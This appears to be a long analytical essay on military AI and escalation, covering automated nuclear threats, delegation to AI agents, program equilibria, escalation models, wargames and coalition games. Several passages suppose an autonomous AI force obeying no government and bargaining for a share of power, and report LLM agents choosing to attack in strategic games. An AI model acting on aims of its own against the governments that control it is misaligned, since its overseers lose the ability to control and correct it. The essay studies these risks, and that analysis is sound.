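The first survey did not support the other three hypotheses about automation. An automated threat did not significantly increase how threatening people found Russia, raise support for military spending, or lower support for nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz think that any explicit nuclear threat, automated or not, pushed answers close to the end of the scale. The survey of MPs had no room for these questions.

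Explicit threats had the predicted effects compared with a vague warning. In the first survey, the share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon rose from 35% after a vague warning to 56% after an explicit threat, and support for using missiles or aircraft fell from 54% to 45%. Among MPs, the average estimate of the chance of nuclear use was 34.3% after a vague warning and 38.5% after an explicit threat under human control. Automating the threat added almost nothing to the effect of making it explicit.

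The MPs' answers only partly fit Schelling's argument that handing a threat to a machine works by making the threat more believable. The MPs were more willing to back down when a machine was in charge, but they did not find the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations, neither of which they tested. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to offer voters. The effect is also fairly small, at 0.18 points on a seven-point scale; the 9-point figure comes from reducing that scale to support or no support. The MPs were also answering a questionnaire, and a cabinet facing a real ultimatum might respond differently.

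### Showing a rival that the wheel is gone

Respondents in the experiments learned that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system, so the experiments tested the case that favours the coercer, in which B sees A's machine. A real government would seldom have that certainty. Horowitz and colleagues point out that automation consists of software, so a state can hardly demonstrate before a crisis what its system will do. A state that automates a threat and cannot prove it is like a driver who tears out the steering wheel but cannot show the other driver that it is gone. The state loses flexibility without persuading anyone, which is how the 10% risk of a crash arose.

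Schwartz and Horowitz return to the problem in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026). A state is very unlikely to show an enemy its source code, because the enemy might find a weakness in it. If automated threats work, states without such a system also have a reason to pretend they have one.

The chicken game illustrates how credible a threat must be to work. Suppose A claims to have the machine and drives straight on. When B holds firm, they crash if the claim is true, but A swerves at the last moment if it is false. As with the threat that leaves something to chance, B should yield if it thinks the claim is more than 18% likely to be true. This supports Schwartz and Horowitz's view that a claim can work without being certain. But suppose one state in ten has such a machine. If three of the other nine bluff, a quarter of claims are true, and B yields. If all nine bluff, only a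 tenth are true, so B holds firm and crashes whenever the claim is true. States will be more tempted to bluff when they gain more from being believed, which gives B more reason to doubt them.

A state could try to show that it is not bluffing by testing the system where others can see, or by making a public announcement that would be embarrassing to retract. Its rivals may also have spies who can check the claim, and they would weigh it against what they already know about the state. An American claim would seem inconsistent with a 2025 defence law that, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. Schwartz and Horowitz note that Russia has made no comparable public commitment. It has also built a semi-automatic system before.

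Even a machine whose threat everyone believes can misfire. If it has probability e of causing a crash although B has yielded, A gets 1 − 11e on average, which is better than the 0 from mutual restraint only if e is below 1/11, or about 9%. If A's payoff from a crash were −1,000 instead of −10, e would have to be below about 0.1%. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system falsely reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought there was a 50% chance that the attack was real and reported a malfunction. The machine in the Estonian scenario would have launched on a false alarm of that kind.

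### Choosing a delegate with different preferences

A machine with a fixed rule does the same thing however the crisis develops. Strategic delegation is a more flexible way to commit, in which a player lets an agent with different preferences make the decision.

Suppose A hands its decision to a delegate that rates a crash at −0.5 instead of −10 and otherwise shares A's payoffs. This delegate prefers crashing to yielding if B holds firm, and prefers winning if B yields, so it always holds firm. B can work this out, so it yields, and A gets +1 by its own payoffs. If B appoints a similar delegate, the two are certain to crash, and both governments get −10.

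States have done something similar with people. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated authority to launch nuclear weapons in various circumstances. A threat becomes more believable when the person who would carry it out is less likely to be deterred by the prospect of retaliation. A government could in principle train an AI system to have the preferences it wanted, although the training might not work as intended.

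A delegate that is only slightly more aggressive can backfire. Suppose A's delegate rates a crash at −5. It still prefers yielding to crashing, so the game is still chicken. In the equilibrium with random choices, B must hold firm often enough to leave the delegate indifferent between holding firm and yielding. Because the delegate rates a crash as less bad than A does, that probability rises from 10% to 20%. The delegate still holds firm 10% of the time, so the risk of a crash doubles to 2%, and A's average payoff falls from −0.1 to −0.3. Real crises may not follow this equilibrium closely, but the example shows that making a delegate slightly tougher does not necessarily make the rival more careful.

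A delegate that always gives way causes the opposite problem. Payne describes a Jaguar Land Rover concept for a self-driving car with cartoon eyes that look at pedestrians about to cross. Payne argues that if everyone knew such cars always stopped, people would step out in front of them whenever they liked, and that the eyes restore some doubt. A military AI system trained by its developer to refuse certain orders could invite similar behaviour from an enemy that knew about the refusals.

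For delegation to work, B has to know the delegate's preferences and know that A's government cannot overrule the delegate. A general's reputation may take decades to form, and foreign governments can study it, but an AI system's owner can retrain the system overnight.

### Programs that read each other's code

Unlike generals, computer programs can be read in full by other programs. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program instead of a move. Each program receives the other's source code and then chooses an action. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no player can gain by submitting a different program.

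*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes Tennenholtz's solution to the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players submit a program that cooperates if the opponent's program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used at the start, where cooperation means restraint, two copies of the program restrain and each player gets 3. If one player submits a different program, the other's program attacks, and the first player gets at most 2. Mutual restraint is therefore an equilibrium, which it is not in the ordinary game.

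The same idea works in chicken. Suppose both states submit the same program, which yields to an exact copy of itself and holds firm against everything else. Both yield, so they avoid a crash and each gets 0. A state that submits a different program faces an opponent that holds firm, so the best it can get is −1. Each state has made a commitment that depends on what the other side does.

This equilibrium is fragile because two programs that behave identically but differ by a single comma would not count as a match. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a mismatch leaves both sides with 2, the same as without the programs. In chicken, it makes them crash. Oesterheld's alternative program cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise does what the opponent's program would do against it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, study a wider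 class of programs that work by running the opponent's program. These are sturdier because they respond the same way to any two programs that behave identically.

A second difficulty is that program games have too many equilibria. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem, which in chicken means that programs can support any outcome that gives each state at least −1. In one equilibrium both states yield, but in another A's program holds firm and B's always gives way. The states would still have to agree on which equilibrium to play, and if each submitted the program from the one it preferred, they could crash.

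### Commitments that are partial or hard to check

In Tennenholtz's model, players choose complete programs simultaneously. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (Center on Long-Term Risk, June 2026) describes players that build up commitments in stages. The paper models bargaining between advanced AI systems, but its structure would also fit two military delegates.

Before the bargaining starts, each side can commit to limits on the program it will use, open or close the channels through which it learns of the other side's commitments, or prepare, for example by thinking longer or developing better ways to commit. Bargaining begins when each side knows the single program the other has settled on. The programs then exchange demands, along with policies for what each will do if the talks fail. If the two sides lock in incompatible demands, they carry out those policies, which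 may mean fighting.

Partial commitments can leave room for a deal. If two states have each committed to demanding 0.6 of a prize, they cannot both be satisfied. If each has promised only that it will never accept less than 0.45, they can still bargain over the remaining 0.1, and each has protected itself against the worst offers. A state can also commit partially by handing its later decisions to a successor with known preferences, which is another use of strategic delegation. But a state that waits before committing fully gives its rival time to commit first.

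A can defend itself by blocking news of B's commitments. In the chicken game, a commitment gains a player nothing if the rival cannot see it. So if A can show that it will not receive such news, B has no reason to commit. DiGiovanni warns that this is risky because B might try the same thing. If B has already committed, A's ignorance brings back the 10% risk of a crash.

DiGiovanni also does not assume that the two sides will reach an equilibrium, because each commits without knowing what the other will do and may guess wrong. The 1% risk in the original chicken game came from an equilibrium in which each side had correctly estimated the other's chance of holding firm. Two states with untested AI systems would have little basis for such an estimate, so the risk could be much higher or lower than 1%.

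The model assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information. Military secrecy undermines both assumptions. A state that inspects a rival's program cannot be sure that the same program will be running the next day or that it has no hidden override, which the rival has good reason to keep in case of a false alarm. Programs that read each other's code also need an openness that armed forces avoid, since a reader might find an input that makes the program yield or stop working. Secrecy also hides the costs and odds that both players know in the simple version of Baliga and Sjöström's model, which adds the risk from hidden costs to the risk from clashing commitments. In a real crisis, both sides might have to act without ever knowing each other's program.

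DiGiovanni expects that private information and imperfect credibility would generally not change which remedies for conflict between AI systems look most promising. That may be right about the remedies, but the danger depends heavily on what each side knows. In the chicken game, the same machine causes no crashes when the rival knows about it, but causes a crash one time in ten when the rival does not.

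## When machines react to machines

Armed forces in contact keep reacting to each other, unlike players in the game of chicken, who each make a single decision. One side's ships fire, the other side's ships fire back, and every reply gives the enemy something new to respond to. If software chooses the replies, the result depends on the rules the software follows and on whether anyone can interrupt it.

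### Richardson's arms race

The classic model of this kind of feedback is older than the digital computer. Between the world wars, the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson used a pair of equations to describe arms races. If x is the size of state A's arsenal and y the size of B's, then

dx/dt = k<sub>A</sub>y − m<sub>A</sub>x + g<sub>A</sub>

dy/dt = k<sub>B</sub>x − m<sub>B</sub>y + g<sub>B</sub>

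Here dx/dt is the rate at which A's arsenal grows. The k terms measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's weapons, and the m terms measure how strongly the burden of its own weapons holds it back. The g terms stand for grievances that would lead a state to arm even against an unarmed neighbour.

If the two arsenals are in balance and A adds one unit, B will eventually add k<sub>B</sub>/m<sub>B</sub> units in response, and A will then add k<sub>A</sub>/m<sub>A</sub> times that number. The disturbance dies out if the product of the two ratios is less than 1, that is, if k<sub>A</sub>k<sub>B</sub> is less than m<sub>A</sub>m<sub>B</sub>. If every m and g equals 1, both arsenals settle at 5 when k is 0.8 on both sides and grow without limit when k is 1.2.

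This is a condition for dynamic stability. It has no bearing on crisis stability, since two states whose arsenals have stopped growing may still be tempted to strike first.

The states in Richardson's model follow a fixed rule without considering where it leads, so they are not really players. He described his equations as showing what people would do if they did not stop to think. Although this assumption is a serious weakness in a model of governments, it fairly describes software instructed to return fire.

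### An exchange of strikes

Suppose A's forces hit B with a strike of strength 1, perhaps by mistake, and each side then answers the other's last strike with one r times as strong. If r is 0.8, the replies have strengths of 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and so on, and all the strikes, including the first, add up to 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5 times the first. If r is 1.2, each reply is stronger than the last, and the tenth is about 6.2 times as strong as the first strike.

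The two sides can follow different rules. If A answers each attack with 1.2 times the violence and B with 0.7 times, each pair of replies multiplies the violence by 0.84 and the exchange fades away. In this model, one cautious side can contain an aggressive one. According to Breaking Defense, experts in a tabletop game run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution reached a compatible conclusion, that safety protocols for drones were worth adopting even if China refused or cheated.

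Each side responds to the strike it believes it has suffered. Suppose both sides have programmed their systems to reply at r = 0.8, but their sensors overstate the damage by half. The effective r is then 0.8 × 1.5, or 1.2, and the exchange escalates inadvertently, although both governments chose a rule that should have ended it. False information can affect people in a similar way. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) recounts how misinformation flooded social media during the short war between India and Pakistan in 2025 and pushed both sides towards more aggressive positions.

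A government might also choose a high r because promising to hit back harder than the enemy did is a reasonable way to deter a deliberate attack. Automating the reply may make that promise more believable. This becomes a problem if the first strike is an accident, because the threat of retaliation can't deter accidents.

Real exchanges would not follow a constant r for long. Arsenals run out, and a rule might answer small strikes with larger ones but large strikes with smaller ones, so the fighting would grow to a certain level and stay there. Escalation may also jump suddenly. Rebecca Hersman, a former head of a Pentagon agency that deals with weapons of mass destruction, calls this "wormhole escalation" and told Keating that it does not require people to hand over complete control. Contaminated data could be enough to push a leader into a drastic decision.

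### What speed changes

The condition for stability does not depend on how fast the replies come. At r = 0.8 the strikes add up to 5 whether ten replies take ten days or ten seconds, and at r = 1.2 they grow at either speed. But speed determines how far the exchange has gone by the time people can step in. A cabinet might need an hour, for example, to find out what is happening and order its forces to stop.

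| Time between replies | Replies within an hour | Strength of the last one at r = 0.8 | Strength of the last one at r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0 | No reply yet | No reply yet |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 0.26 | 3.0 |
| 5 minutes | 12 | 0.07 | 8.9 |
| 1 minute | 60 | Almost 0 | About 56,000 |

The last figure is larger than any arsenal could supply, so the fighting would have stopped by then for lack of weapons. In the left-hand case, where r = 0.8, speed does no harm and ends the incident sooner.

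However, the speed of a reply also depends on how long the weapon takes to reach its target. A cruise missile flying just below the speed of sound needs five or six minutes to cover 100 kilometres, whether a person or a machine chose the target. Cyberattacks and close-range defences can operate within seconds, but a long-distance exchange of missiles would probably resemble the middle rows of the table more closely.

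An AI system could still shorten the time a state has to decide, without anyone intending it. The nonproliferation scholar Stephen Herzog described to Keating a case in which the United States tries to hit a Chinese target with a conventionally armed intercontinental missile and the launch fails. A battle-management system might then reassign the strike to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. The switch would be efficient, but it would leave China seconds instead of minutes to decide whether it was under nuclear attack.

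### Flash crashes and flash wars

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, has warned of a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides escalate a conflict faster than people can understand it. He compares this to the stock market "flash crash" of 2010. According to Keating, the Dow Jones index lost nearly 9% within minutes and recovered in less than an hour, and trading programs reacting to one another were blamed.

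The crash shows that programs can produce a result none of their owners wanted, even when each does roughly what its owner intended. It is weaker evidence about how a war would unfold, because stock markets have a common authority. On the day of the crash, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in an important stock-index contract for five seconds, and prices steadied when trading resumed. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Two states at war have no common authority that can stop both sides at once, and losses such as a sunk ship cannot be reversed.

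Markets also have a built-in restraint. When a share falls far below its value, investors can profit by buying it, which pushes the price back up. A country under attack has no comparable reason to respond with less force as the attacks get heavier.

In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre proposed "circuit breakers" for autonomous weapons. A state could install one on its own. In the exchange model, the fighting ends when one side stops replying, because the other has nothing left to respond to. A real enemy might exploit the pause, though, and a state that expects this will be reluctant to install one. If both sides had to pause together, each would need a way to know that the other had paused.

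### What happened when people played

RAND tested the idea in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. The lead researcher, Yuna Wong, describes the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). A future China dominates its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to counterbalance it, and all sides have AI and autonomous systems. The researchers wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed would lead to escalation at the same speed.

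RAND reports that the speed of the autonomous systems in this game led to inadvertent escalation. To show resolve, players also changed how much autonomy their systems had. This is risky because the level of autonomy also affects what happens after an accident. The enemy may not notice the signal, since nobody can see from the outside how autonomous a weapon is. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate. A program that misses such a signal will keep responding at its usual rate.

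RAND calls the report exploratory. Without a matching set of games with slower systems, it is hard to tell how much of the escalation was due to speed and how much to the scenario or the players. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) distinguishes games that explore a new problem from games that researchers repeat many times to support general conclusions. RAND's game is the first kind. It is useful for showing that experienced people could imagine machine-speed escalation and play it out, but it gives no estimate of how often such escalation would happen.

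The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, ran two exercises in early 2023, which it describes in *Algorithmic Stability*. The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. All of them played Green State, whose ally Orange State had a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike. The researchers scripted Purple's moves so that it became more violent over three rounds whatever the players did.

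The researchers randomly assigned players to two groups. One group knew how capable Purple's AI was, while the other knew that Purple used AI but not how far it had built AI into its decisions.

In the first round, players chose three responses from a menu of 24 covering diplomacy, information, military action and economic pressure. The groups did not differ significantly in their overall strategy or in the average severity of their choices, and over 60% of players in each group combined several kinds of response. But players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest signals ten times, compared with four times in the other group. Players who did not know preferred moderate signals, which made up 60% of their choices, compared with 36% for those who knew. CSIS interprets the moderate signals as attempts to probe what Purple could do.

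In the second round, Purple's missiles killed about twenty Orange soldiers and four Green advisers, and players had to choose which part of Purple's military network to attack. Players who knew about the AI tended to choose the part that made decisions, partly to slow the crisis and give people time to respond. The others tended to choose the weapons, but this difference was not statistically significant either. Some players worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its algorithms with old information and make their advice worse.

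In the third round, Purple struck Green's satellites, early-warning radars and airfields and threatened to use nuclear weapons. The groups still gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk, but their conventional responses now differed significantly. Players who knew about Purple's AI preferred limited strikes, while those who did not know hit back harder, arguing that a stronger blow would prevent a larger war.

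CSIS takes the results as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory, but the design does not support that conclusion very well. Purple had AI in both groups, so the experiment compared known AI with unknown AI and never tested a rival without AI, a group CSIS itself recommends adding. With 29 players, the experiment could easily have missed moderate effects. The one significant difference may also be due to chance, since six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time. And because Purple followed a script, nothing the players did could calm it down or provoke it further, so the game measured how people reply to a strike but not how a rival responds to that reply.

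The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider has led several years of wargames on AI and escalation at Stanford's Hoover Institution. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports on one with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised the US president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan in 2026, with Chinese militia boats crowding an American carrier group. The group's commander wanted to switch on an AI system that would coordinate all the ships' defences. The system would be 25–30% more effective in combat if it could fire without human approval.

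The researchers told some teams that the system had judged threats correctly 70–85% of the time in tests, and told others 95–99%. They also varied how well the crew was trained. Neither accuracy nor training made a significant difference to the rules of engagement that teams recommended. This is somewhat worrying, because the scenario later includes hundreds of incidents in three days. In 200 encounters, a system with 99% accuracy would misjudge about two, while one with 70% accuracy would misjudge about sixty.

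By the second half of the game, the president had switched the system on regardless of the team's advice, and a destroyer had fired on the militia boats, causing many casualties. Some teams then heard that China was moving to take control of the sea and air around Taiwan. Others heard that China was angry but calling for calm, and that its boats had withdrawn. Teams chose their response based on what they thought China intended, whereas a program that looked only at the size of the last strike would have responded the same way in both cases.

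Teams were also fairly consistent. The probability of an aggressive second move was 94% after an aggressive first move and 65% after a de-escalatory one. Lamparth and colleagues count economic sanctions and intelligence gathering as aggressive, so the 65% does not mean that most teams that began by de-escalating went on to choose war.

Keating took part in a later version in autumn 2025, playing a senior Chinese officer. His team heard that the system had reached 95% accuracy in tests. Every group required human approval before the system could fire, and kept that requirement as the crisis got worse. The system malfunctioned anyway and killed American personnel. The malfunction was scripted, so it isn't evidence of how often such systems would fail. The players' caution is more informative, although they made their choice in a conference room rather than on a ship with missiles approaching.

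All three sets of games had few runs and uncontrolled variables, which *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) describes as normal in wargaming but unacceptable in other sciences. Only RAND reports a spiral between automated forces in its game. The CSIS and Hoover games are better at showing how people react to one scripted event, and they suggest that people mostly look for ways to slow a crisis.

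### Would governments give up control?

Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could help cause a nuclear war by amplifying blind spots in human thinking, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information during a crisis.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, accepts that faster conventional warfare could frighten governments into dangerous policies, such as launching nuclear weapons on warning of an attack or letting lower-ranking commanders launch them. But he thinks many alarmed arguments assume that states will act against their own interests. Armed forces want weapons that work, and leaders want to control when a war escalates, so they have good reasons not to automate the most dangerous decisions. Faster detection of a launch might also give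 leaders more time to think. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, also sees a great deal of hype about how far military AI will transform deterrence.

So the disagreement is largely over whether governments and their officers will recognise the danger and act on it. Horowitz does not assume they always will. He expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and to judge it accurately only with experience. He cites experiments by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events that the aid missed and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. A human in the loop is a weaker safeguard if that person behaves the same way.

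Horowitz thinks training and familiarity will reduce the problem. That seems plausible for systems people use every day, but less so for nuclear early warning, where operators may never see a real attack and developers have to train the software on simulated ones.

States can also end up in danger without acting foolishly. Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to let machines respond without human approval. Each state that automates adds a risk of accidents that lowers both states' payoffs by 1. A state that automates alone also gains a speed advantage, which lowers the other's payoff. The table shows A's payoffs when that advantage is worth 3 and when it is worth 0.5.

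| Choice | Edge worth 3 | Edge worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep human approval | 0 | 0 |
| Only A automates | 2 | −0.5 |
| Only B automates | −4 | −1.5 |
| Both automate | −2 | −2 |

When the edge is worth 3, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both states automate and each gets −2, although both would be better off if they both kept human approval. When the edge is worth 0.5, both states keep human approval because neither can gain by automating, whatever the other does.

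The size of the edge corresponds closely to how confident a state is in its second-strike forces, the nuclear weapons that would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate. Horowitz considers this confidence decisive. A state that fears losing everything in the first few minutes has much more to gain from speed than one with submarines that nobody can find, because the latter loses little by waiting for a human decision. Horowitz therefore expects automation to tempt North Korea or perhaps Pakistan more than the United States.

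AI could itself weaken that confidence if drones and sensor networks could continuously track mobile missile launchers or submarines. Horowitz doubts this will happen soon. A launcher may have moved by the time a missile arrives, and tracking submarines would require better batteries and underwater communications as well as better software. He acknowledges that the danger would grow if these technologies advanced faster than most experts expect.

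His argument is strongest for the decision to launch nuclear weapons. It is much less reassuring about ships, aircraft and drones, where waiting for approval can mean losing the ship, and where speed may give a large advantage even between states with secure nuclear forces. A conventional battle that machines decide quickly could then put pressure on the decision to launch nuclear weapons. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave Keating the example of a war over Taiwan. If the United States were so much better at using AI that it was close to a quick victory, China might feel pressure to use nuclear weapons right away.

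## What a third player does to the balance

The games of bargaining, chicken and retaliation in the earlier sections all have two players. A third could be another state or, if one could exist, an AI system with aims of its own. In the two-state bargaining model, there is always some peaceful deal that both sides prefer to war, and they fight only because they keep secrets or can't trust each other's promises. With three players, there may be no peaceful deal that all of them prefer to war.

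### War without secrets or broken promises

*More dangerous than dyads* (Gallop, 2016) models three states that disagree about a policy, represented as a point on a line. Each state has a favourite point, a military strength and a cost of fighting. All three states know these values, and any agreement they reach is binding. A state's payoff is 1, minus the distance between the final policy and its favourite point, minus its cost of fighting if it fights.

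The game starts when a neutral mediator proposes a policy that all three states would accept or, if there is none, the middle state's favourite. The states then decide simultaneously whether to accept the proposal or attack one of the others. If only two end up fighting, the third chooses whether to join. Each state's chance of winning is its share of the total strength in the war, and the winner imposes its favourite policy.

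Two states can always settle in this model because both compare the offer with the same war. Suppose A wants a policy of 0, B wants 0.5 and they are equally strong. A war between them would produce a policy of 0.25 on average. A will accept anything up to 0.25 plus its cost of fighting, and B will accept anything down to 0.25 minus its own cost, so both will accept 0.25.

A third state, C, is as strong as the others and wants a policy of 1. C compares the offer with the average policy it would get by fighting, which is 0.5 against A and 0.75 against B. In one of Gallop's examples, fighting lowers A's payoff by 0.125, B's by 0.5 and C's by 0.1. If nobody ever joined a war between the other two, A would accept no policy above 0.375 and C none below 0.65, so there would be a war.

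The option to join a war can restore peace. If A attacked B, C would rather lose 0.1 by joining than let the other two settle the policy without it. A three-way war produces 0.5 on average, so A now accepts anything up to 0.625. A would also join if C attacked B, which lowers the minimum C accepts to 0.4. Any policy between 0.4 and 0.625 therefore keeps the peace. Gallop sees this kind of deterrence in the Taiwan Strait, where China expects the United States to intervene and so tolerates policies it might otherwise fight over.

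Deterrence can also fail. In another example, B is three times as strong as each of the others and wants 0.1. A and C each lose 0.1 by fighting, and B still loses 0.5. A would rather attack B than accept anything above 0.36, even though C would join in. C would rather attack A than accept anything below 0.4, because B would lose too much by fighting to defend A. No offer satisfies both A and C, although their limits are only 0.04 apart.

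The same example shows how weapons that reduce a state's losses from fighting could matter. If A and C each lost 0.12 by fighting instead of 0.10, both would accept 0.38. Smaller losses for those two can therefore cause a war even when every state knows what the others would lose, which never happens in the two-state model. Smaller losses for B have the opposite effect. If B lost only 0.2, it would defend A, C would settle for as little as 0.225, and any policy between 0.225 and 0.36 would keep the peace.

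To see what raises the risk of war, Gallop solved the game for 6,888,000 combinations of strengths, costs and favourite policies. War broke out in 75,051 of them, or about 1.1%. That figure depends on the values used, so it does not estimate how often real disputes lead to war. Comparisons between cases are more useful, and they show that war was generally more common when the states wanted very different policies and when their strengths were similar. An AI system whose aims were far from those of every government would be a dangerous third player by the first measure.

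Gallop tried a version of the model in which two states fighting together are stronger than the sum of their forces. A small alliance bonus changes little, while a large one makes wars rarer but brings more states into those that occur. Secrecy can even prevent war in this model, since a state that overestimates the moderates' strength may accept a policy it would otherwise fight over.

Real disputes with more participants turn into wars more often. In the data Gallop cites, 2% of militarised disputes between two states became wars, compared with about 10% of disputes with three states and 15% of those with more than two. But serious disputes probably attract more states, so these figures don't show how much of the difference a third participant causes.

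### Two states, an autonomous force and a prize

A policy affects all three states at once, but territory or money can be divided so that each state keeps its own share. Gallop shows that three states dividing such a prize can always find a division they all prefer to war, as long as each fights for itself. If two of them can combine forces and share the winnings, there may be no such division.

Suppose states A and B have 40 units of military power each, and an autonomous force that obeys neither has 20. The three have to divide a prize worth 100. Any two can seize the whole prize from the third, but none can seize it alone.

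In their 1954 paper *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure power in such situations. In their method, players join a coalition one at a time, in random order. The player who turns a losing coalition into a winning one is pivotal, and a player's power index is its chance of being pivotal. Here the second player to join is always pivotal. Each player comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has an index of one third. The force has half the strength of either state, but it is equally valuable as an ally. Its index would be the same if it had 2 units and each state had 49.

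If the force obeyed A, by contrast, A would control 60 units and could seize the prize alone. Whether the weapons obey A or make their own choices therefore matters more here than their number.

The index says nothing about whether a division would last. Call the three shares a, b and m, where m goes to the machine. No pair can gain by breaking away only if each pair already holds at least as much as it could seize:

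a + b ≥ 100

a + m ≥ 100

b + m ≥ 100

Adding the three conditions counts every share twice, so 2(a + b + m) must be at least 300 and the prize would have to be worth at least 150. It is worth only 100, so every division leaves some pair with a reason to break away. If A and B take 50 each, the force can offer A 60 and keep 40. B, which now has nothing, can then offer the force 50, and the counteroffers can continue without end.

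The set of coalition-stable divisions is called the core, and in this example it is empty. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (2009) gives the general rule that, in games where a coalition either wins everything or gets nothing, the core is empty unless at least one player has a veto, meaning that no coalition can win without it. If seizing the prize took 70 units, a winning coalition would need both A and B. Each would have a veto, the force would have no power, and any split between the two states would be in the core.

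War costs can also make a division safe. If a coalition loses c by fighting, a pair gains only 100 − c from seizing the prize, so the right side of each of the three conditions becomes 100 − c. Adding the conditions gives 200 ≥ 300 − 3c, so c must be at least 33⅓, a third of the prize.

| Cost of a coalition's war | What each pair must already hold | Safe divisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | None |
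| 20 | 80 | None |
| 33⅓ | 66⅔ | Only equal thirds |
| 40 | 60 | Any in which nobody gets more than 40 |

*Coalitional Game Theory for Communication Networks* (2009) also uses the borderline case as an example, in which each pair can secure two thirds of the total and only an equal division is in the core. In the military version, an equal division gives the force a third of the prize with a fifth of the power. Dividing the prize 40-40-20, in proportion to strength, is safe only once war costs 40. Weapons that make fighting less costly could push the cost below both thresholds, and then no division would be safe.

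An unreliable force could make a deal easier. *Solving Cooperative Reliability Games* (2012) shows that a game with an empty core can gain a stable division if players sometimes fail at random. Say war costs nothing and the two states always perform as expected, but the force works only half the time. A state and the force would then win an average of 50 to share between them. If A and B already have 50 each, neither can do better by allying with the force, but one of them can if it works more than half the time.

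### Why a pair might not break away

The pairwise conditions assume that partners will share the prize as they agreed. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) studies groups whose members cannot make binding promises. Suppose A and the force eliminate B. A then has 40 units against the force's 20 and can take everything, so a force that looks ahead will refuse to join. The paper shows that, under majority rule, coalitions of two are generally unstable for this reason, and that a group of three can be stable as a result, unless one member is far stronger than the others.

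Exactly equal partners are an exception. A and B have 40 units each, and neither could overpower the other once the force was gone, so they could safely exclude it. If they had 41 and 39, the weaker state would have reason to refuse, and all three players would have reason to keep the current division.

So mistrust can help prevent a war when there are three players, even though it can cause one between two states. Better commitment technology might then be dangerous. If A could prove to the force that it would share the prize, for example with a program the force could read, the two could attack B together.

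Other studies of three-power systems also reach different conclusions about how dangerous they are. Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, finds that systems with two to five states can be stable and that, in one well-defined sense, three is the most stable number. Niou and Ordeshook (1986), in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, assume that leaders care about their country's survival as well as its resources. This matters in the example because a state that fears elimination has reason to protect a rival it might need later. Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, argues from three ancient and early medieval cases that three-power systems are more warlike than those with two powers or with more than three. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of the number of powers from the other differences between them. The formal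 models identify more clearly what matters, which is largely whether partners can trust each other after they win.

### Language models with two and three players

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested the effect of a third player, using language models in place of governments. The experiment used OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Sonnet. In each period, every agent chose to attack or do nothing. The game ended after the first period with an attack, or after ten peaceful periods.

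The prompt ranked the outcomes as in the prisoner's dilemma but gave no numbers. Attacking alone was best, followed by mutual restraint, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacked. In the basic version, two agents played without exchanging messages or knowing how many periods the game would last. Chupilkin then changed one feature at a time by adding a third agent, announcing that the game would last exactly ten periods, or letting agents send public messages. Each model played 20 games of each version, 320 games in all. The table shows how many ended in war.

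| Model | Two players | Three players | Two players, known end | Two players, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Gemini | 18 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 15 | 19 | 20 | 6 |
| Sonnet | 0 | 6 | 20 | 0 |
| All (of 80) | 52 (65%) | 65 (81.3%) | 80 (100%) | 34 (42.5%) |

Chupilkin reads the rise in war from 65% of two-player games to 81.3% of three-player games as a sign that extra players make agents more afraid of being attacked first. But a third player also adds another agent that might attack. If agents decide independently and 35% of two-player games stay peaceful, each agent holds back with probability √0.35, or about 0.59. All three agents then hold back with probability 0.59³, or about 21%, so 79% of three-player games would end in war even if no agent became more aggressive. Under this assumption, the extra agent alone would account for about 14 of the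 16 percentage points.

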